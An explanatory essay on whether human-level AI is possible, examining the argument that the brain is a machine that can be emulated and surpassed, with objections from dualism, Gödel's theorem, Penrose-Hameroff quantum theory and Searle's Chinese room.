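# Is human-level AI possible? The argument that biological intelligence can be reverse engineered and surpassed

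## The argument in four steps

Human-level AI is an artificial system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, whether or not it is conscious. Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed since about the 1940s over whether such a system is possible. One common argument that it is starts from biology. People are intelligent, and they are physical things. Engineers can take physical things apart, learn how they work, build others like them and then build better ones.

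The argument has four premises:

1. A person is a machine, in the sense of a system of parts that obey physical laws and interact lawfully. Such a machine need not be a digital computer.
2. People can find out how this machine works, or can copy it without fully understanding it.
3. An artificial system with the same workings would be as intelligent as a person.
4. A designer with better materials and methods than evolution had can improve on the result.

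Premises 1 to 3 support the conclusion that human-level AI is possible, and premise 4 extends it to AI that surpasses human intelligence. Engineers call the work in premise 2 reverse engineering, which means finding out how an existing thing works well enough to build something that does the same job. Someone can consistently accept some premises and reject others. For example, a neuroscientist might be certain that the brain is a machine but doubt that anyone will ever understand it.

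### Early history

Premise 1 is much older than the computer. Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a French physician, published *L'homme machine* (*Man a Machine*) in 1747. A century earlier, René Descartes had held that animals are automata and that only people also have an immaterial soul. La Mettrie rejected this exception and argued that the brain by itself produces thought. His evidence was that fever, sleep and drugs alter the mind and body together. The inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had already made a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck, and La Mettrie wrote that a talking man would take more skill but no longer looked impossible. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) dismissed the question "can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a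 hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would do well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of guessing right after five minutes.

The comparison with flight comes from *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), an essay by Hans Moravec, then a robotics researcher at Stanford. Birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane, and aircraft far surpassed them within a few decades of the first successes. Moravec thought that brains likewise show that intelligent machines are possible. He blamed the early failures of aviation on engines too weak for their weight, and thought computers had a similar problem. He estimated that those of the 1970s were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human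 nervous system at tasks such as vision. Aeroplanes do not flap their wings, so the comparison supports the possibility of thinking machines without favouring imitation of the brain. It also shows that "surpass" needs a measure, since airliners fly faster and carry more than birds but cannot land on a branch.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) states the argument precisely enough for critics to challenge each step. He argues that the human brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that if they do, there will be AI. He concludes that, "absent defeaters", there will be AI before long.

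Several of these terms have special meanings. To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, so an emulation does not have to predict what a particular person will say next. "Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers keeps the term narrow because the conclusion that AI will arrive unless something prevents it would be almost trivial.

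He argues from biology that the brain is a machine, since every other organ appears to be a complex system of law-governed parts and nothing marks the brain as an exception. He gives two reasons to think people will be able to emulate it. First, a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and a close enough simulation of the physics will emulate any machine. Second, biologists understand and simulate living systems better every decade, with no apparent limit. The first reason shows at most that no law of nature prevents emulation, because simulating a brain particle by particle would take vastly more computation than simulating it cell by cell. The claim that people will be able to do it in practice rests on extrapolating from past progress, which is a weaker kind of support.

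The last premise, that an emulated brain would be AI, follows almost by definition. An emulation reproduces human patterns of behaviour, and Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is measured only by behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs. He does this to set aside a long dispute over whether a machine that acts intelligently really understands anything. He argues that a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. The argument therefore leaves open whether an emulated brain would have a mind.

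Chalmers also defines three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. After hearing Chalmers speak, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that he refused to define these terms, though the 2010 paper defines them.

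Emulation by itself reaches only the lowest of these levels, because past a certain point, making an emulation more faithful to the brain does not make it more intelligent. For the step to AI+ (premise 4), Chalmers relies on "extendible methods", which are ways of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve.

### What "human-level" means

The average person and the most intelligent person set very different standards, and a machine could take years to get from one to the other. Software has also never had the same mix of strengths as people. Moravec described a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that already did symbolic algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people experienced in those fields. The computers of the time were worst at seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning, which people do most naturally. By the time a machine with such uneven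 abilities reaches the human standard at its weakest task, it will be far above that standard at others. A machine may never be merely equal to people at every task, so "human-level" makes more sense as a minimum.

Turing saw a related difficulty in his own test. A machine might think in a way quite unlike a person and so fail to pass for one, just as a person pretending to be a computer would fail at once because their arithmetic is slow and inaccurate. He answered that this difficulty doesn't matter if a machine does play the game well. Passing the test can therefore show that a machine has an ability, but failing it does not show that the ability is missing.

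Angshul Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and denies that "human-level intelligence" defines a property at all. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the common name for roughly the same idea.) One of his reasons is that "human" is not a fixed standard, because people vary with culture, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks count, how to combine scores on them, or how much time and equipment to allow. He adds that people are not general problem-solvers, since they do well in environments they have adapted to but fail at large sums that are trivial for a machine.

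Majumdar replaces the phrase with a relation, which he writes AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, Π, *B*). A system *A* counts as general only relative to a family of tasks *T*, a probability distribution *μ* over those tasks, a measure of performance Π and a budget of resources *B*. To prove that the distribution matters, he takes any system that does better on one task than on another and sets the pass mark between the two scores. The system passes if every task drawn is the easier one and fails if every task drawn is the harder one. Since the system is the same in both cases, being general cannot be a fact about the system alone.

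The proof is sound, but it would apply to any ability that comes in degrees. By the same reasoning, no person is generally intelligent until the tasks are specified, yet people do science and run hospitals. Majumdar also makes the stronger claim that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as general, but his proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. He does not argue that progress in AI must stop, and he accepts that claims about a system's competence make sense once they specify the tasks, the measure and the resources.

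The argument from biology doesn't need the word "intelligence". Chalmers had already dropped the word in one version of his own argument, partly because psychologists disagree over whether any single quantity deserves the name. He instead uses specific cognitive capacities that allow comparison between systems, such as programming ability. The argument from biology can similarly use a list of tasks, such as proving a theorem, diagnosing a patient, writing a large program, and learning an unfamiliar job from a month's instruction, each with a stated time limit and set of tools. For each task, some human brain can do it. If brains are machines, then for each task some machine can do it, and we can then ask whether people could build another machine that does it as well or better. No single person has to be good at all the tasks, because a collection of machines could match a collection of people.

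People who are good at one task tend to be good at others, but Chalmers warns that this need not hold for artificial systems. If it doesn't, a machine's success at programming is poor evidence of its judgement, and anyone who claims human-level AI has to demonstrate each ability separately.

### Possible, buildable, soon

"Human-level AI is possible" can mean three different things. The weakest claim is that it is possible in principle, meaning that no law of nature or logic rules it out. Turing was asking about this when he set aside the computers of 1950 and asked whether "there are imaginable computers which would do well" in his game. A stronger claim is that people can build such a system in practice, with resources they could obtain. Moravec made this claim when he wrote that if a thing has evolved naturally, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. The strongest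 claim is that human-level AI will come soon. Moravec also expressed this view in his 1978 essay, where he hoped for machines equivalent to humans "perhaps by the next decade".

The predicted machines had not appeared by the end of the 1980s, which refuted the forecast. That failure had no bearing on whether human-level AI is possible in principle, but it had some on the practical claim. Chalmers, writing before the large language models of the 2020s, concedes that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult by 2010, and that so many failed predictions, several of them reasonable at the time, ought to change beliefs significantly. His own position shows how much the claims can differ, since he thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

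Brains directly support the weakest claim because they are an existence proof, an actual case that shows something is possible. If a person is a machine, then matter can take a form that does everything a person does. But an existence proof doesn't show how to build the thing. The Sun proves that nuclear fusion can release energy, yet decades of work have not yet produced a fusion power station. Moravec's step from "it evolved" to "people can design it" therefore needs more support than the existence of brains, and part of that support has to come from how evolution produced them.

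The existence of brains does not settle how to build human-level AI. Engineers might copy a brain neuron by neuron, learn its principles and build something simpler on them, or search for a different design that does the same work, for example by machine learning or artificial evolution. Chalmers doubts only that programmers will write a human-level system directly, and leaves the other routes open. The online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes a similar point on the page *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?* It describes brains as enormously complicated machines whose parts people can study, then adds that a machine could do the work another way. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and found its winning moves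 by very different means from his. If a different design can succeed, premise 2 describes only one way to human-level AI, and proof that nobody will ever copy a brain would not rule out the others.

### Where the objections fall

Premise 1, that a person is a machine, faces two main objections. Followers of Descartes hold that something nonphysical, such as a soul or consciousness, helps produce behaviour. If engineers could neither imitate nor create it, human-level AI might be impossible. Chalmers, who has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, finds little evidence for this strong form of it but does not consider the matter entirely settled. The second objection comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems of logic, that people are more sophisticated than any machine.

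The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose object to premise 2 because they think no computational machine could ever emulate human thinking. Chalmers replies that the argument never required a computer. Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanical system but thinks it uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If so, people might build an artificial system that uses them too. Another objection to premise 2 is that the task is possible in principle but intractable, meaning that the resources it needs grow too fast with the size of the problem for anyone to finish it.

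John Searle and Ned Block reject premise 3. They argue that an emulated brain might behave exactly as a person does and still have no mind or intelligence. Their objection doesn't affect a conclusion about behaviour alone, which is why Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. A more serious doubt about premise 3 is that intelligence may depend on a living body, so a copied brain without one might not even behave intelligently.

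A critic of premise 4 could argue that people are already as intelligent as any system can be, that no easy path leads from systems like them to more intelligent ones, or that humans can create intelligence only up to the human level. Chalmers raises these possibilities himself and thinks none of them very plausible at the outset, partly because it would be a coincidence for the limit to fall exactly at the human level.

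## Whether a person is a machine, and whether that machine is a computer

People often conflate the claim that the brain is a machine with the claim that a computer can do whatever the brain does, but Penrose, for example, accepts only the first. Physiology supports the first claim, while the second depends partly on mathematics and partly on what the laws of physics turn out to be.

### Evidence that the brain is a machine

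Physiologists understand the nerve impulse better than almost anything else in the brain. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre. They based the equations on measurements made with the voltage across the membrane held fixed, but the equations also reproduced the shape of a freely travelling impulse. They gave its speed as 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 in a real fibre. Human neurons have more kinds of ion channel but fire in the same general way, and the equations for them also contain only physical quantities, with no separate term for the mind.

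Much evidence also shows that changing the brain changes the mind. Anaesthetics remove consciousness, an electric current applied to the visual cortex makes people see flashes of light, and damage to particular regions can leave someone unable to recognise faces. La Mettrie cited the effects of fever and drugs as similar evidence. But a dualist can accept all of it by holding that the soul uses the brain as an instrument, and that a damaged brain hampers the soul as a broken violin hampers a good musician. The two sides disagree about whether neurons ever fire when the ions and chemicals around them would not have made them fire.

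### What a dualist has to claim

Many dualists have no objection to the argument from biology. Some, called epiphenomenalists, think that brain events cause conscious experiences but that experiences cause nothing. If they are right, everything a person does, including talking about their experiences, has a complete physical cause, so a good enough copy of the brain would behave the same way. Dualism challenges premise 1 only if, as Chalmers puts the objection, something nonphysical plays a substantial part in what the brain does.

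Anyone who believes that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain should be able to say roughly where it does so. Descartes chose the pineal gland. John Eccles, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on nerve cells, made a more detailed proposal with the physicist Friedrich Beck in 1992. When an impulse reaches a nerve ending in the cortex, the ending often fails to release its packet of chemical transmitter. Beck and Eccles thought that release depends on a quantum event, for which physics gives only probabilities, and that a mental intention makes release more likely. An intention could then change what a neuron does without adding energy, because it would alter only the probability of release.

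This avoids a conflict with the conservation of energy, but it still conflicts with quantum theory, which fixes the probabilities. If Beck and Eccles were right, nerve endings would release transmitter more often during a deliberate action than their physical state implies. Nobody has observed this, but physiologists cannot yet measure release at millions of nerve endings in a person who is deciding what to do. The case against interaction is therefore an induction from simpler preparations in which physical causes are enough. The induction is strong because every process physiologists have isolated has fitted it.

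Even a nonphysical cause might not prevent human-level AI. Chalmers thinks that if consciousness helps produce behaviour, there is little reason to think we couldn't emulate its role. If intentions affected neurons in a regular way, an engineer could in principle measure the regularity and build something that followed it. Turing gave a theological version of this reply in 1950, arguing that people who build a thinking machine no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have a child. A dualist who wants to rule out human-level AI therefore has to add that the nonphysical cause follows no pattern anyone could imitate, and that it would never become attached to an artificial brain.

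### What Church and Turing proposed

The claim that a computer could do whatever the brain does often rests on the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church put forward independently in the mid-1930s. The thesis is narrower than many people suppose, because it concerns only what logicians call effective methods, such as long division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for an effective method. It must consist of a finite number of exact instructions, give the result in a finite number of steps if nobody makes an error, be something a person could carry out with only paper and pencil, and demand no insight or ingenuity from that person.

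Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. His thesis was that such a machine can calculate anything that an effective method can. Nobody can prove this, because "effective method" is an informal idea, but Church had defined calculability in a very different way, and the two definitions cover exactly the same functions. Turing also showed that one universal machine can simulate any other if the other machine's rules are written on its tape. Modern computers work on the same principle.

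Turing was describing human clerks, then called "computers", who did calculations by rote. The Church-Turing thesis therefore implies nothing about brains, because it covers only methods that require no insight, which leaves out the abilities in dispute. Yet Searle, a critic of AI on other grounds, wrote in 1992 that the thesis makes it trivially true that a digital computer can simulate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Church's and Turing's arguments give no support to claims about simulating physical systems. Searle's conclusion requires a separate argument that the brain's operations amount to steps a Turing machine can follow.

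We cannot prove by mathematics alone that every possible machine is limited to what Turing machines can do. No Turing machine can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. But suppose a machine took one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. It would complete infinitely many steps within two seconds. It could write "0", run the program in question, and change the "0" to "1" if the program stopped. After two seconds the answer would be on the tape. This description contains no contradiction, so if nobody can build such a machine, the reason is physical.

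### Deutsch's physical principle

The physicist David Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed a principle that does cover brains. It holds that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every physical system that can exist with finite resources. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer running it from the original system. "Finite means" requires that each step involve only a finite part of the machine and follow a rule that someone could write down.

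A Turing machine fails this test in classical physics. Classical quantities such as position vary continuously, so a classical system has more possible states than a Turing machine has finite inputs. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knew, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. It can calculate only the functions of whole numbers that a Turing machine can, but it does some tasks faster. Later writers mostly use a weaker thesis, that a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any specified accuracy. A version in Quanta Magazine (2015) uses a quantum computer and requires the simulation to be efficient.

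Deutsch insisted that his principle is an empirical claim. Pocket calculators work, he wrote, because the laws of physics happen to permit objects whose behaviour matches addition and multiplication, and different laws might have permitted more or less. He imagined a physical theory that predicts a device able to solve the halting problem. Experimenters could refute the theory by finding a program that the device classified as running for ever but that finished on an ordinary computer. If such a theory passed its tests, physicists would have to give up the principle. They treat the conservation of energy the same way, as a rule that no single observation can refute but that they would abandon if a well-tested theory contradicted it.

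Nobody has derived the principle from known physics, partly because, according to Quanta Magazine, physicists do not yet know how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity. They therefore cannot say whether a computer could simulate an evaporating black hole. In *On whether we’re living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also describes a difficulty with simulating known theories that distinguish left from right, including the Standard Model of particle physics. When physicists divide space into a grid so that a computer can handle such a theory, an extra symmetry appears that the original theory does not have. Researchers have made progress on ways around this problem.

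Mathematicians have also found possible counterexamples to the thesis that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can start from a state that a computer can describe exactly, yet evolve in a way that no Turing machine can compute. No one knows whether such a starting state can occur in nature. In 1980 Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, argued that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any deterministic machine with discrete parts, provided the parts have a minimum size and the signals between them have a maximum speed. His argument does not extend to continuous systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the thesis remains an open question.

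The question is much less open for brains than for the universe as a whole. Brains are warm and slow, and ordinary chemistry governs the known workings of their cells. Black holes and exotic starting states cast doubt on a principle about every physical system, but to extend that doubt to the brain, a critic has to show that the brain uses something like them.

The physicists Mir Faizal and Lawrence Krauss, with two colleagues, argue from results about undecidability, including Gödel's, that no algorithmic theory could describe all of physics and that the universe therefore cannot be a simulation. An essay in reply, *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation*, objects that they confuse deciding a question about a process with running the process. A computer can run any program one step at a time even though no general method can predict whether the program will stop. Similarly, a computer could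 reproduce what a brain does from moment to moment even if no algorithm could answer some questions about the brain's distant future.

### How close a simulation has to be

The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky rejects Chalmers's claim that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes. He therefore finds the emulation argument unconvincing, according to *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), an overview of a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper. Plotnitsky also suggests that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a related claim, that nobody can obtain the mathematical models an emulation would need.

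Chalmers answers the point about complexity with a rough timetable. He expects that by the end of this century people will be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and how those connections change. He allows another century for any remaining structure inside neurons that matters to intelligence, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these estimates are not science. They also assume that detail inside the cell stops mattering below some level, so they don't address the view that it matters at every level.

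A better answer is that the brain itself is noisy. Ion channels open and close at random because of heat, and nerve endings often fail to release their transmitter. People think coherently despite this, so intelligence cannot depend on the exact position of every molecule. If a simulation's errors were smaller than the brain's own noise, and no more systematic, its behaviour would differ from the person's about as much as the person's own behaviour could have varied by chance. The two would soon diverge in detail, just as a weather model diverges from the actual weather while still producing realistic storms. That would be enough for Chalmers's argument, which requires only approximate patterns of behaviour. Plotnitsky's doubt would matter if the brain amplified some microscopic process that is not random and that no computer can approximate.

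### Simulating a brain and being a computer

A computer can simulate a stomach, but that doesn't make the stomach a computer, and the same is true of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* uses the name "computational theory of cognition" for the view that a mind's computations cause and explain its behaviour. Someone could reject that theory and still think that a computer can reproduce everything the brain does.

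The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, in the same symposium as Plotnitsky, denies that the brain is computational. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2015), in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, argues that it is. He concedes that scientists have a poor record of comparing brains to the latest technology, as when Descartes thought of a hydraulic pump and Freud of a steam engine. Marcus thinks critics usually picture a computer as a device that loads a program and executes one instruction after another, and he considers their objections weak even so. Some object that brains do many things at once, but computers now do so too. Others object that brains may work with continuous quantities and computers with digits, but most early computers were analogue, and nobody knows which description fits the brain. On emotion, he points out that structures such as the amygdala receive signals, combine them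 and send signals on, like the rest of the brain.

Marcus's replies work partly because he defines "computer" broadly. He calls the brain a computer because it is "a machine for processing information in lawful, systematic ways", and almost anyone who accepts premise 1 could agree to that. The definition doesn't establish that a Turing machine could do the same processing, and Lucas and Penrose argue on mathematical grounds that it couldn't.

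### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so exact that a machine could check every proof. Take any formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence *G* of arithmetic that is true if and only if *F* does not prove it. If *F* is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it cannot prove *G*, and so *G* is true. Lucas, and later Penrose, used this result to argue that mathematicians are not machines of Turing's kind. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

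1. Suppose that some machine produces exactly those statements of arithmetic that a certain mathematician could ever prove.
2. A machine that produces statements by fixed rules is equivalent to a formal system. Call it *F*.
3. By Gödel's theorem, if *F* is consistent, there is a true sentence *G* that *F* cannot prove.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true.
5. She can therefore prove something that the machine cannot, which contradicts line 1.
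6. The same reasoning defeats any other machine, so no machine can match her.

Critics mostly accept the first three lines and reject line 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. But *F* contains everything she could ever prove, so she would have to know that her own reasoning will never lead to a contradiction. People don't know this about themselves. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a system that he thought was a secure basis for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from it.

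Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which makes the problem worse for Lucas. If the mathematician is equivalent to *F*, she, like the machine, cannot prove the consistency that line 4 requires. The argument has to assume that she can do what the machine cannot, which is what it was supposed to prove.

Lucas replied that people are fundamentally consistent, because their contradictions are mistakes that they withdraw when they notice them. But a machine could do the same, and correcting errors doesn't guarantee that none remain. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that the mathematician might be a machine without knowing which one. She can construct *G* only from a full list of *F*'s rules, and nobody has such a list for a human being. Turing had already made a more general reply in 1950, when he accepted that every particular machine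 has limits but observed that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them.

Even a sound version of the argument would matter less for human-level AI than Lucas supposed. It would show that, for each machine, some person can prove a peculiar sentence of arithmetic that the machine cannot. A machine with that limitation could still diagnose patients, write software and prove most of the theorems that mathematicians care about.

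### A theorem about trusted systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use Gödel's and Turing's methods to prove the narrower result that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time. The systems they consider either answer a question or reply "don't know". A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct, and a group of people trust it if they assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving each problem that a person can provably solve.

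In the simplest case, the system *A* gives a verdict on whether a computer program always finishes, and its verdict on a given program never changes. Now consider a program that is written to get *A*'s verdict on itself. If the verdict is that the program always finishes, the program enters an endless loop. If *A* gives any other reply, the program stops at once. An accurate *A* can't reply that the program finishes, because the program would then loop forever, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts *A* can work this out in a few lines, but *A* can never give the correct answer.

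This version assumes that *A* always finishes its work and never acts at random. To remove both assumptions, Panigrahy and Sharan have the program check a written record of *A*'s reasoning instead of calling *A* directly. They also extend the theorem to verifying that a program never enters a harmful state, and to planning, by treating a program's successive states as positions in a puzzle. Retraining *A* to handle the program that defeats it doesn't help for long, because the same method produces a new program that defeats the retrained version.

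The paper's definition of accuracy excludes any AI system that ever makes a mistake, and it excludes people for the same reason. The paper also proves a similar result for systems that state probabilities, provided the probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but the system always declines to answer about that program. Neither result covers systems that are occasionally wrong by more than 0.25, or human experts, who all make errors that large.

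The definition of human-level reasoning is also much stricter than the usual one, because it excludes a system that matches people on every problem but one. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their theorem concerns the worst case and that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

People conclude that the program stops only because they trust, without proof, that *A* is accurate. If they are wrong, the program may run for ever. Another computer that made the same assumption could produce the same short proof. The theorem therefore shows a difference between a system and anyone who trusts it, whether person or machine. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley posed a similar problem for Lucas with a sentence to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert it. Everyone else can assert it consistently, and nobody thinks this shows that Lucas is less intelligent.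 Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not trying to show a gap between people and all AI systems.

### Penrose and Hameroff's quantum proposal

Penrose took the Gödel argument to show that mathematicians do something no algorithm can do, and he looked for the physics that would allow it. The equations of known physics seemed computable to him, so he turned to a part of quantum theory that physicists still dispute. A quantum particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, yet a measurement always finds only one. Penrose proposed that gravity causes this change, called collapse. In his theory, a superposition of two arrangements of matter lasts about *ħ*/*E*, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *E* is a gravitational energy that grows with the difference between the arrangements. He also proposed that the outcome of collapse is not always random and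 that no computer could calculate it.

The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested where this might happen in the brain. Neurons, like other cells, contain microtubules, hollow tubes of protein that give the cell its shape and carry materials along it. In his joint theory with Penrose, proteins in the microtubules enter superpositions that collapse together, and each collapse is a moment of consciousness. Scott Aaronson's *Can computers become conscious?*, a reply to a talk by Penrose, lists the theory's ingredients as Gödel, quantum gravity, microtubules and uncomputability. The theory depends on all four, and without the Gödel argument there is little reason to expect anything uncomputable in the brain.

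Many physicists doubt that superpositions could survive in the brain long enough to affect thought. Contact with surrounding molecules destroys a superposition in a process called decoherence, which happens faster in warm, wet surroundings. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that decoherence in the brain takes between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, with microtubules at the slow end of that range. The brain processes that accompany thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer.

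Hameroff and two colleagues answered in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs. After changing his assumptions about the size of the superposition and the electrical properties of its surroundings, they calculated that it would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. The original theory linked conscious moments to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles per second, so a superposition would have to last about 25 milliseconds, which is 250 to 2,500 times as long as they had calculated. They suggested that energy from the cell's metabolism might make it last long enough.

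Experiments have since somewhat encouraged the theory's supporters. In 2024 Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and found that they took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane. This is evidence that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but not evidence of superpositions, because microtubules also do ordinary mechanical work in neurons and the drug could have acted through that. In the same year another group reported a collective quantum effect in how microtubules absorb and emit ultraviolet light at room temperature. Such effects last a tiny fraction of the time that a nerve impulse takes, and nobody has shown that they influence when a neuron fires.

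Even long-lived superpositions in microtubules would not show that the brain does something no algorithm can, as Penrose claims. The quantum computer that Deutsch described can calculate exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine. If the brain used quantum mechanics in its standard form, a conventional computer might be too slow to simulate it, but engineers could use a quantum computer instead. The brain would be beyond both kinds of computer only if quantum collapse followed a rule that no algorithm can reproduce. That would be new physics, and no experiment has found any sign of it.

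### If the brain does something no computer can

Even if Penrose is right, the brain would still be a mechanism, so Chalmers's reply that people might build the same process into an artificial system would still apply. Neurons are made of common elements and follow chemical laws, and there is no obvious reason why only neurons could use that process. The reply also applies to Dreyfus's argument that people do not think by following rules for manipulating symbols. He allowed that the brain might be another kind of mechanism, such as a network of simple connected units, which people can also build.

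The logician Selmer Bringsjord tried to block this reply by arguing that people can do things no Turing machine can, that AI cannot do them, and that a system at the level of a Turing machine can never create one above it. Chalmers objects that the last claim holds only for a computer restricted to its own resources and to digital inputs and outputs. A computer that could observe and manipulate the physical world could direct the assembly of a device whose materials carried out the uncomputable process. The computer would need to calculate only the instructions for building the device. Chalmers adds that mice, apes and Einstein might all be at the level of Turing machines, which would leave plenty of room for more intelligent systems without any exotic physics.

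The reply preserves the claim that human-level AI is possible in principle, but somewhat weakens the claim that people can build it. If human reasoning depended on uncomputable collapse, no program on a conventional chip could fully reproduce it, however fast the chip. Engineers would first need a theory of quantum gravity or something close to it, which physicists have sought for most of a century, and then a way to control delicate quantum states in a working device.

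## Whether intelligence needs a living body

Some critics of premise 3 accept that people are machines but believe that only a living machine can think. Some of them mean that a computer would have no understanding or consciousness, however well it performed. Others mean that it would perform worse than a person. Human-level AI is defined by performance, so the objection counts against its possibility only if a non-living system will fail some task.

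### The Chinese room

John Searle published his best-known argument against thinking computers in 1980 and restated it for a general audience in *Can Computers Think?* (1984). He imagines himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he finds the shapes of the symbols in the rule book and passes back whichever symbols it specifies. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

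Searle uses the Chinese room story to argue that no program is sufficient for a mind. He says programs are purely formal, so their rules refer only to the shapes of symbols (syntax). Thoughts are about things (semantics), and syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Some critics reply that the room as a whole understands Chinese even if the man inside doesn't. Searle answers that the whole room has no more access to the meanings than the man does. Other critics would put the program in a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle replies that if he were inside the robot's skull, he would still be shuffling symbols without knowing that some of them came from a camera.

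A computer simulation of a storm does not make anyone wet, and Searle sees no reason to expect a simulation of thinking to think. In his words, "no simulation by itself ever constitutes duplication." But he does not claim that only living things can have minds. He says that a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person would presumably think, and that Martians with green slime in their heads might think too, provided the slime had causal powers equal to the brain's. He accepts that engineers could build a thinking artefact, but he argues that running a program would not be enough to make it think.

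In *Could a Machine Think?*, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990) reject Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. They say it assumes almost everything he wants to prove, and they use an analogy to show why his Chinese room doesn't support it. After the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves, a critic could have waved a magnet in a dark room, seen no light, and concluded that electromagnetic forces could never amount to light. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is too low for the eye by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese room understands nothing, but deny that this shows symbol manipulation can never produce understanding.

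Their reply undermines Searle's proof without showing that programs can understand. Maxwell had independent evidence for his theory, because the speed he calculated for electromagnetic waves matched the measured speed of light. Nobody has similar evidence that the right program produces understanding.

The Churchlands also ask which of the brain's causal powers a thinking machine would need, since some, such as the power to smell bad when rotting, are surely irrelevant. They regard this as a question for experiment, and cite an artificial retina that Carver Mead's group built at the California Institute of Technology. The chip contained no neurochemicals, but it responded to real light in real time, and its output closely resembled that of a cat's retina.

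Searle's argument does not imply that computers will fail at any task. In his story, the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and he expected computers to become much better at simulating human behaviour. The comparison with a storm works less well for abilities than for consciousness. A commenter in *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that a simulated calculator really adds. A simulation can't produce a storm's wind and water, but it can produce information, which is all that a calculation, a diagnosis or a proof produces, so a simulated doctor that names the right disease has given the patient the right diagnosis.

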